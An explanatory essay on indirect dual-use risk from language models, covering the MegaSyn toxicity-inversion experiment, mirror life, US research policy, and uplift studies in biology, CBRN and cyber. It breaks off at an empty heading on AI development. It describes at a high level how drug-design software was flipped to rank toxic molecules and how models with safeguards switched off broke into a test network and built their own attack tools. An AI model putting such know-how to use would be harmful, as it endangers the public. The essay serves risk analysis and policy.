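# Indirect dual-use risk from language models: containing dangerous technologies that cannot yet be named

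## What is indirect dual-use risk?

Indirect dual-use risk is the risk that people use one technology to build another that does harm. A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Most writing on dual use concerns things that are dangerous in themselves, such as pathogens or toxic chemicals. In *Conceptualizing dual use* (2024), the philosopher Martin Hähnel argued that large language models also carry indirect risk. Nobody knows in detail what people could build with these models, and Hähnel concluded that containing the risk poses problems that the standard discussion of dual use doesn't cover.

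Suppose that a chemist with modest programming skills asks a language model to help write a program that proposes new molecules for use as medicines. Later, someone else gets a copy, uses it to search for poisons instead, and takes the best candidates to a laboratory to make a weapon. The language model contributed to that weapon, even though its output included no poisons and the chemist was not looking for any.

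The later half of that chain has a precedent. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a 2021 conference about how software like its own could be misused. The company's researchers had never considered this before. Their program, MegaSyn, generates candidate molecules and normally penalises those it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, they made it reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical warfare agents. Many of the rest were new and were predicted to be more toxic than the publicly known agents. Sean Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the account of the experiment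 that he published in 2022 with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi.

The team worked only on a computer and made none of the molecules, as King's College London reported in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), and a predicted lethal dose is only as reliable as the model that predicts it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review of computational drug design, takes the experiment to show how easily the owner of such a system can repurpose it to do harm. Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, still found the alarm unreasonable, given how many chemical warfare agents already exist. A new poison does add little danger if an attacker could already make an old one just as deadly. But novelty may still matter, since D'Alessandro, Lloyd and Sharadin, in *Large Language Models and Biorisk*, expect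 new agents to get past screening that looks for known ones.

MegaSyn is not a language model, so the experiment covers only the step from specialised tool to candidate weapon. Hähnel cites it for that step but overstates it a little when he writes that drug-discovery systems can serve to "construct biological weapons". The team worked on chemical agents and did not construct any.

The evidence for the earlier step, from language model to specialised tool, comes from other sources. D'Alessandro and colleagues describe systems that connect a language model to Python code, expert chemistry software and laboratory robots. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes language models, which may lower the barriers for non-experts, from biological design tools. It warns that combining the two could raise the worst harm biological agents can do while making those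 agents broadly accessible. A user may not have to build the tool. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), one analysis counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, and developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. For many purposes, the specialised program in the middle of the chain already exists, but a novice lacks the skill to run it.

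### The meanings of dual use

The phrase "dual use" comes from arms control, where it refers to technologies intended for civilian use that also have military uses. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) describes both this sense and a broader one from biology, in which the same techniques can improve human health or help a hostile government or individual make a weapon. The two senses only partly overlap, because terrorists are not military users and an army can use a technology in ways that few people would call harmful, such as vaccinating its own soldiers.

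The broader sense of dual use suits language models better and is the one that matters for indirect risk. In this sense, a technology or piece of knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of software that improves chemical synthesis, which may support both medicines and toxic substances. The drawback of this definition is its breadth, since it also covers a kitchen knife. Hähnel finds four definitions in use and notes that the broad ones are unspecific, while the legal one, from the EU's export-control regulation, is far more precise but applies only to exports.

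Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) found in *Thorny Roses* that the civilian/military test fits only some language technology projects. For their field, they define dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts whose makers had no harmful intent. This definition leaves out harms that nobody intended, such as gender bias in machine translation, and systems whose main purpose is already harmful, where their example is the prediction of reoffending. A survey in spring 2022 informed the wording. Only 48 people completed it, mostly in Europe and North America, so its percentages deserve little weight, but the answers show that these professionals had in mind disinformation and other manipulation, oppression of marginalised groups, and surveillance.

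Direct dual-use risk is the risk that people use a technology itself to do harm, as when a fraudster has a language model write fraudulent letters. In the indirect case, the technology leads to a second one, the downstream technology, which causes the harm. Hähnel also uses the terms first-order and higher-order risk. His first-order example is the gene-editing method CRISPR/Cas9, which a person can apply directly to produce a dangerous organism. Elsewhere in the same paper he uses "indirect" more loosely, for any danger that needs further conditions before it becomes real, such as a sensitive publication that falls into the wrong hands. Nearly every danger is indirect by that standard, so the narrower meaning, which requires a downstream technology, is more useful.

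The distinction matters because an indirect risk can pass through an honest user, and a developer who looks only for customers with bad intentions would miss it. In the example of the chemist's molecule program, someone maliciously reused the program, under Kaffee and colleagues' definition, but nobody misused the language model, which served the purpose its developer intended.

### Why the uses of a language model are open

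A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a passage and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Some developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. Such a model has open weights, and its developer cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

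Users tell a language model what job to do in ordinary language each time they use it, because its training doesn't assign it a single job. The job may be a translation, a tax question or a piece of software. MegaSyn, by contrast, returns molecules whatever its owner wants from it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. A developer can't infer a model's possible uses from its general level of ability, because its abilities are uneven. The report describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. The only way to learn whether a model can help with a given task is to think of the task and try it.

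Hähnel builds his argument on this openness. He sets it out in a long endnote, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. Language models both spread and generate knowledge.
2. They can spread technical knowledge that already exists, including dangerous knowledge. His example is a terrorist who obtains instructions for a bomb.
3. They can also help to create new technologies. His example is a specialised AI system that someone produces with a language model and then uses maliciously.
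4. In both cases the risk of the language model derives from the risks of the further technologies.
5. Nobody knows in detail which technologies those are.
6. So containing the risk involves special challenges that the standard discussion of dual use does not know in this form.

Steps 2 and 3 differ in how well they support the conclusion. Instructions for a bomb are an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Libraries and websites already pose this risk. Someone who has such knowledge can in principle put it on a list of things a model should not explain. The uncertainty in step 5 matters most for step 3, where the product may be something that no expert has seen.

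Indirect risk is not new in itself, either. Chemistry textbooks and lathes both help people make other things, including weapons. Hähnel himself counts gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, among the sources of higher-order risk. His case therefore rests on breadth and uncertainty, and he seems to waver on how much difference they make. He writes that the challenges are not known in this form from the standard discussion, but a few lines later he calls the risks "largely unfamiliar from earlier technologies", a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

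### Listed, unlisted and unconceived technologies

"Unknown" can mean several things here. A listed technology is a dangerous technology named in a law, a treaty, a control list or a developer's safety policy. VX, for example, is named in the Chemical Weapons Convention. An unlisted technology is one that some people have thought of but that isn't named on any list. The new molecules from the MegaSyn experiment are an example. The company has their structures on file, and they aren't listed individually, although a rule written for a whole family of chemicals might still cover some of them.

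An unconceived technology is a dangerous technology that nobody has yet thought of. Nobody can give an example, because thinking of one would make it an unlisted technology instead. Hähnel places such technologies among the "unknown unknowns" of a knowledge matrix and describes their dual-use potential as entirely indeterminate.

A technology can also move between these groups, sometimes quickly. On the morning of the MegaSyn run, nobody had thought of most of those new molecules, and by the evening they were in a file. But the team had steered the search towards compounds like VX, so the molecules were of a familiar kind, and any toxicologist would have known what to fear from them. A measure aimed at a familiar kind of danger may still work against examples that nobody has thought of. Containment is harder when nobody has conceived of the kind itself, and the experiment offers no evidence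 about that case.

Containment means any measure that keeps people from obtaining or using a dangerous capability, or that limits the harm if they do. Threat-specific measures, such as a filter that blocks questions about VX, work only once someone has named the danger. Threat-agnostic measures work without anyone knowing which danger will arise. Better ventilation, for example, protects against many airborne germs. Many measures fall between these two types. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends, among other things, human authorisation for high-risk experiments that an AI system proposes. This step needs no list of threats, but the person authorising an experiment has to recognise that it is high-risk.

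Developers' own policies depend on being able to name a danger. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The tests usually aim to measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with other available resources, such as a search engine or a textbook. Von Csefalvay's complaint about nerve agents is about uplift, since he doubts that the new molecules give an attacker anything the old ones do not. To measure uplift, researchers have to choose a task, and they can hardly choose one that nobody has thought of.

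### How the standard discussion works

The standard approach to dual use is to name an item or type of experiment, weigh its benefits against its dangers, and then control it. The best-known example is the 2004 National Academies report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* calls it the most influential document on biosecurity since the attacks of September 2001. Its executive summary lists seven "experiments of concern", which are those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a disease agent resistant to useful drugs, make a microbe more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which hosts it infects, let it escape diagnosis or detection, or turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon. Under the proposal, a scientist who plans such an experiment declares it on a form. A biosafety committee at the scientist's institution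 weighs the potential benefits against the potential danger, then either approves the work or refers it to a national committee and, if necessary, to the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Journals then oversee publication voluntarily.

This scheme depends less on known items than Hähnel's contrast might suggest. Most of the seven categories describe an experiment's result, whatever the organism, so they can apply to a pathogen that does not exist yet. The committee counted "entirely new classes of threat agents" among the possible results of research. It acknowledged that its list covers only microbes, and only experiments that were feasible in 2004 or that its members could foresee in the near future. They thought it unwise to look much further ahead and expected that the list would need to be expanded.

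The review also depends on a scientist who knows that the planned experiment falls into one of the categories and who works at an institution with a committee to receive the form. The chemist who asks a language model for help with a molecule program is not experimenting on a microbe, has no reason to declare anything, and may not belong to an institution.

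## Why is containment harder when the technology is unknown?

The 2004 scheme starts with a scientist who recognises that an experiment is dangerous. Most measures against the misuse of language models also start with someone recognising a danger. Ordinary containment has five tasks:

1. Name the danger.
2. Test whether the model helps people bring it about.
3. Set a threshold, which means deciding how much help is too much.
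4. Block the help, for example by training the model to refuse or by filtering its answers.
5. Watch the materials that people would need.

The last four tasks all depend on the first. A tester needs to know which weapon to ask about. Nobody can say how much help is too much without some idea of the harm. Engineers who train a filter need examples of what it should catch, and a chemical supplier needs to know which orders to query. If nobody names the danger, people can do the other four tasks well and still miss it.

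Rough arithmetic shows how much depends on the first task, naming the danger. Let *p* be the chance that someone names a danger in time, *s* the chance that the other tasks stop a named danger, and *g* the chance that something stops an unnamed one. The overall chance of stopping it is *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *g*. With *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.1 (invented values), the result is 50%. Perfect tests and filters (*s* = 1) would raise it only to 55%, while better naming (*p* = 0.8) would raise it to 74%. Threat-agnostic measures aim to raise *g*, and increasing that alone to 0.5 would give 70%.

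### The five tasks applied to a nerve agent and to mirror life

For the nerve agent VX, people know what each containment task involves, though they may do it badly. The Chemical Weapons Convention names VX. Chemists know how it is made, so they can write test questions that measure uplift. Its lethality is well known, which helps a developer decide how much assistance to tolerate. Engineers can collect examples of requests that a filter should catch. The Convention's schedules also cover nerve agent precursors, so governments know which sales to control.

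Mirror life, meaning organisms built entirely from mirror-image biological molecules, is a harder case. Many molecules come in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but researchers can already make some mirror-image components. In 2022, for example, Yuan Xu and Ting Zhu reported using a mirror-image enzyme to produce mirror-image RNA.

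A developer who worked through the five tasks for mirror life in the autumn of 2024 would probably have failed at the first. Mirror life was unlisted rather than unconceived, since a few people had already considered its dangers, but nobody had analysed them thoroughly. That December, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published the first thorough analysis, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, and most had at first doubted that the bacteria could pose major risks, so a developer who consulted the leading experts might well have been reassured.

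The remaining tasks would have failed as a result. A tester might have asked the model about mirror-image proteins to gauge its skill in chemistry, but would have taken a high score as good news. Without an estimate of the harm, the developer would have had no basis for a threshold. The developer would also have had no reason to filter out the requests, which would have looked like drug research. Mirror-image molecules resist breakdown in the body and may make long-lasting medicines, and Adamala and colleagues want work on them to continue. As for materials, they set out the danger and proposed considering a system to monitor purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA in the same article.

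This reconstruction may be too pessimistic. A rule that models must not help create any new self-replicating organism would have covered mirror bacteria without naming them, and researchers have since tested whether models can identify the danger. But someone would have had to write such a broad rule and apply it to a project that respected scientists considered worthwhile.

### From the warning to the present policy

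The group released its findings on 12 December 2024 (JCVI, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"*, 2024). Its 38 members argued that immune systems, which recognise many molecules by their shape, might respond poorly to mirror bacteria. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many other predators might not eat them. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. It acknowledged that its analysis was uncertain and judged that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. It recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

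Scientists responded quickly. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the original authors described this response in Think Global Health a few months later, and wrote that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They also described plans for conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and a separate study by the US National Academies. They did not think scientific self-restraint would be enough, and asked for durable policy.

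On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) partly addressed this problem by adopting a policy that prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research. Agencies have 180 days to issue guidance on applying the new policy.

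The prohibition applies only to federal funding, and another footnote acknowledges that stopping such research by all US entities would take further legislation. The government strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight but does not require it. Purely computational research, including software that designs new forms of biological agents, is still allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. A language model's contribution would mostly fall into this category. The White House will convene a group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology, but the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

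Eleven days after the policy's date, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. This was slightly out of date because the footnote was a limited response, but a ban on one source of funding is far from the durable policy the scientists had requested.

### Hähnel's matrix of knowns and unknowns

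Hähnel approaches the difficulty more abstractly. He sorts dual-use problems by what people know and by whether they are aware of knowing it.

| Category | Meaning | Examples | Control and prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Things people are aware of and understand | Weapons with a clear end use | Possible |
| Unknown knowns | Things people do not realise they know | Nuclear materials, experiments that make pathogens more transmissible, tacit knowledge | Possible |
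| Known unknowns | Things people know they do not know | Disruptive AI systems, including language models | Difficult |
| Unknown unknowns | Things people do not know they do not know | Nascent future technologies | Difficult |

Hähnel places language models among the known unknowns and, two pages later, also uses them to illustrate the unknown unknowns. These classifications are compatible if the first is about the models themselves and the second is about what people might build with them. People know that language models have undiscovered uses, but knowing this doesn't help anyone identify a particular one.

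Below the table he claims that dual-use potential increases with ignorance, which makes methods of control less and less effective. He offers little proof. The first half of the claim looks wrong, because a technology's capacity for harm does not depend on what people know about it. Mirror bacteria, for example, did not become less dangerous when 38 scientists described them. Ignorance does, however, widen the range of outcomes that nobody can rule out.

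The second half is more plausible for threat-specific measures. Hähnel leaves out the reason, which follows from the five tasks. Threat-agnostic measures do not have this weakness.

Attackers also can't set out to build a weapon that nobody has thought of, so shared ignorance gives some protection. That protection fails if an attacker learns of a technology before the people who could contain it, or if someone builds it without noticing the danger. For mirror life, the more obvious danger was that someone would build it unknowingly, since the researchers who had begun early work were motivated by curiosity and useful applications.

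### Waiting and searching

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that waiting to see what a technology does makes it harder to control. People can easily change a young technology but can't predict its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised innovating in small steps, keeping systems flexible, and learning quickly from mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

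Language models raise this dilemma twice, first for the model and then for whatever people build with it. A developer can alter a model most easily before release, when no outsider has used it yet. Once the developer releases the weights openly, it can't recall the copies. Evidence about a dangerous technology developed with the model will usually arrive even later, after someone has built it.

Collingridge's advice also assumes that the first mistake is survivable. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) rejects the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing harms as they appear, and calls prevention the only reliable defence. RAND's key takeaways, as they appear in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, add that there are few reliable early warning signs and that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment.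 These are judgements about an organism that nobody has observed. But the case is also evidence that the dilemma does not always hold, because scientists worked out the danger at least a decade in advance, largely from existing experiments and established biology.

That success suggests searching for unnamed dangers deliberately, but the search creates an information hazard. Experts who list these technologies will also produce ideas that attackers could use. A test for each technology needs questions and correct answers, which may help an attacker more than the name would. Model developers, suppliers and regulators need the list to do the later tasks, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Restricting the list to a small group avoids much of that risk but prevents everyone else from acting on it.

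For mirror life, the group chose to publish. The post *Biological risk from the mirror world* supports that choice, arguing that people can avoid the threat only if they have common knowledge of it. RAND also considers secrecy infeasible and destabilising, because the materials are available worldwide and many countries have scientists with relevant skills. Publication was easier to justify here than it often would be, because a malicious reader could do little with the article for many years, while a well-meaning scientist could drop the project at once. Secrecy might be better for a weapon that a small group could build within months, and people who search for unconceived technologies cannot know beforehand which kind they will find.

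### Can a broader list solve the problem?

Another way to name a danger without knowing its details is to describe the kind of harm it does. Grinbaum and Adomaitis tried this for language models in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023). They took seven categories of biological research that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, had identified in 2007, and rewrote each one for generative AI.

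Some of the translations are loose. The biological category for work that disrupts immunity becomes one for AI-generated content that outpaces watermarks and fact-checking. A wider range of hosts becomes a wider range of people who can afford to carry out an attack, and a more susceptible population becomes a society that relies on AI-generated content. The last category replaces a novel pathogen with new capacities that lead to novel types of harm. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on language models counts as dual-use research of concern, but do not want to prohibit it.

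Most of their examples are direct risks, such as disinformation and phishing. They cover downstream technologies mainly through malicious code and the category for novel harms. That last category is broad enough to include technologies no one has conceived of, but it would also include every capable model, because a reviewer could hardly certify that such a model will never lead to a new type of harm. The reviewer would still have no particular danger to test for.

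The two researchers acknowledge part of this. They warn of "unknown unknowns", misuses that existing foresight and benchmarks fail to anticipate. Yet their recommendations begin with standardised benchmarks, which contain only tasks that someone thought to include. They also recommend testing by independent people, who may find something unexpected by chance. Their proposed definition of dual use has a similar problem, because it requires a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. That requirement sensibly excludes kitchen knives, but it can't be met for a technology that nobody has conceived yet.

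They also acknowledge practical limits. The biological framework looks ahead only to the short or medium term, and it works largely by controlling government research money, which the major AI developers do not rely on. Even in biology, they write, the advisory board's recommendations had no lasting impact on science, partly because scientists could hardly apply some of the wording, such as the instruction to consider scenarios that were highly unlikely but still credible.

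*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes how US policy moved in 2026 from a limited list of pathogens towards the potential consequences of research. The new rules could reach work on any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). This is an improvement, because an agent no longer has to be listed to be covered if someone recognises what it could do.

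Yet the drafters named mirror organisms in a footnote to the category for "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent". They presumably added it there because a bacterium built from scratch doesn't obviously enhance anything. Their seventh category covers only eradicated or extinct agents, although the advisory board's version also included novel ones.

The policy also provides for independent review of research that might lead to one of the seven outcomes. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes this because he thinks no number of lists can cover every possibility. Hähnel agrees that lists are always incomplete, and adds that they become less practical as they grow. Review by people who exercise judgement is more flexible than a list, but it still depends on someone suspecting a problem. Most of the scientists who later warned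 about mirror bacteria did not suspect one at first, even though they were among the people best qualified to.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that computers, libraries and schools also help people build things that nobody foresaw, and few people want to contain them. Hähnel similarly argues against lists because risk potential alone would justify listing knives or computers. Indirect risk is indeed not new in kind. But a language model, unlike a library, answers the user's own question and can also write programs. A computer is a closer comparison because it also runs whatever people give it, but it helps only people who already have a program or can write one. A language model removes part of that requirement, so its users need less skill. How much this matters depends on uplift. If the uplift is small, the objection largely succeeds, and models should be treated more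 like libraries.

Another objection is that every weapon requires physical steps that governments can control. Whatever a model suggests, a person still has to obtain materials and make the weapon work. Nuclear weapons are the best example. Grinbaum and Adomaitis contrast language models with uranium and plutonium, which are rare, heavily regulated and internationally monitored. Mirror life also supports the objection, because the difficulty of the work kept anyone from creating it before any policy on it existed. Adamala and colleagues want to preserve that difficulty, so that anyone who tries faces several expensive, slow and scientifically demanding steps.

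This is a strong reply, but it still depends on being able to name the technology. The group could say which components to restrict only because it had worked out what a mirror bacterium would require. Controls on a whole class of work, such as laboratory licences, depend less on such knowledge and may cover technologies that nobody predicted. They don't help much when the downstream technology is a program, because it may need only an ordinary computer.

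A third objection is that the argument is sound but applies only to technologies nobody has conceived of, and there may not be many of these. Listed technologies already have controls, and those that someone has thought of but not listed can be added once that person speaks up, so only unconceived technologies are beyond all five tasks. But nobody can count unconceived technologies. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2023 that AI could aid technologies not now imaginable. They could hardly give examples, but a sceptic's guess that there are few has no better support. Deciding what to do about a class of unknown size is a problem of choice under ignorance.

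The objection is weaker for unlisted technologies such as mirror life. People had thought of mirror life before the 2024 warning, but the five tasks would probably still have failed. The US government then took 19 months to prohibit federal funding, and the prohibition does not cover privately funded work. Threat-specific measures can miss an unlisted technology during such a delay. The delay mattered little for an organism at least a decade away, but it could matter a great deal for a dangerous program that someone can write and run on equipment they already own.

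## Which technologies have models been shown to help build, and where does the evidence stop?

Researchers have measured what language models contribute to only a few kinds of technology: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, tools for cyberattacks, and AI systems themselves. They disagree about what the results mean, partly because their studies answer different questions. Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry offered a way to keep those questions apart in *The PPOu Framework* (2024). An assessor picks an AI system, X, and a malicious use, Y, and then works through three stages:

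1. Plausibility: can X do Y at all?
2. Performance: how well does X do Y?
3. Observed use: do people actually use X to do Y?

A single demonstration can establish plausibility. Performance takes measurement, and uplift also takes a comparison group without the model.

### Biology

The best evidence on performance in biology comes from a randomised laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet but no AI tools. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Neither group received training in the techniques. Participants worked on five tasks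 that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three. One more success in the model group would have made the counts equal. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

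After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without reached the step. The trial makes a very large effect of mid-2025 models unlikely, but it is weak evidence that they had no effect.

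The reason the models didn't help more is disputed. One explanation is that the work requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by doing it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models may not make much difference.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another cause in the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which is a purely computational step. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, so laboratory skill looked like the bottleneck. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones.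 Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the hands-on step from 21% to as much as 41%. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others would not necessarily have done as well. Still, the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

Lack of laboratory experience may also be a weaker barrier than it seems. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, as do some of the people behind the transcript analysis. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale is more sceptical. He says in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a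 virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The same article describes another relevant skill, working out why a delicate experiment failed and fixing it next time.

The uplift is much larger for tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biological tasks. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, while recent models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. A novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a good answer, so test scores for the model alone can overstate how much it helps a user. The gap between novices with models and models alone could shrink as people get better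 at using models, even if the models do not improve.

Newer trials have not settled the matter. In a small study described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection had novices write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either its Beam model or Kimi K3, another developer's model. This comparison measures what releasing Beam would add when Kimi K3 is already available, not how much either model adds to a search engine. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials with more capable models. No laboratory trial of 2026 models on the scale of Hong and colleagues' seems to have been published yet.

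#### The dispute over the quality of the evidence

In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reach the much more alarming conclusion that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. In conversations with three models from 2024, they obtained accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They also doubt the importance of tacit knowledge, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

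Their conversations are evidence that the risk is plausible, but they don't show whether a novice could carry out the guidance, or how much further the novice would get with it than with published papers. Supporting the title's claim that the models increase risk would require that comparison.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), Aidan Peppin and colleagues had already reviewed studies of language models as sources of information and of specialised AI tools for biology. They found the field immature, often speculative and not very transparent about its methods. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and called for clearer theories of how AI would lead to harm and rigorous tests of those theories. Their criticism of methods applies well to Brent and McKelvey but less to Hong and colleagues, who registered their design in advance, had a control group and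 measured laboratory work. Their reassuring conclusion about risk is harder to apply in 2026 because it concerned weaker models.

Governments and journalists also read the evidence differently. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, reports that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. That may be true of some tasks, but it is a stronger claim than Hong and colleagues' results support for the whole sequence. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, from February 2026, notes that the warnings rest on limited evidence and that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened. The absence of attacks is only mildly reassuring, because successful biological attacks were already very rare before language models.

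### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Hardly anyone has run controlled studies outside biology. The largest recent one is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026), in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased model, and some planned first without the model and then with it. Subject experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model.

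The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, the rise was statistically significant, and it appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. Only uplift in the radiological domain met this standard. In the chemical domain, the model helped people revise the practical parts of their plans but not the science. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift.

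Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, yet the model gave no material uplift there. Good instruction does not provide uplift if people can do about as well with a search engine. Brent and McKelvey's poliovirus conversations do not rule out this possibility.

Gupta and colleagues set a high bar for "material uplift", so a model that fell short of it may still have given some help. The nuclear result covers only plans to acquire and smuggle nuclear material, not bomb design. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are expert opinions about what would have worked. Amazon added protections against the radiological uplift before releasing the model, and a repeat of the test no longer showed that uplift.

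The researchers chose each participant's weapon and target, which is the study's most important feature for indirect risk. This made the plans comparable, but it also meant that no participant could discover a new weapon and that the researchers could not find out whether the model would have suggested one.

### Cyberattacks

Computer security allows a stronger test, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a hardened network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier AISI tests, it had no planted route for the attacker. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

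GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at AISI's cyber range. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A year earlier, AISI had put models' success rate on apprentice-level security tasks at about 50%.

The models received a goal and no instructions for reaching it. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. A model that breaks into a network poses a direct risk, but the tools it writes are downstream technologies that an attacker could keep and use elsewhere. This is probably the clearest evidence so far of a language model building a harmful technology without being told what to build.

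AISI attached many caveats to its results. It had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, one important security feature was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small and unlike those of most real organisations. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so there is no uplift figure to compare with the biological one. Engadget reports that AISI still regards the results as a minimum. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but told organisations to reassess their risks.

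Cyber is also the domain where evidence of observed use is easiest to find. Engadget mentions that online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack.

### AI development

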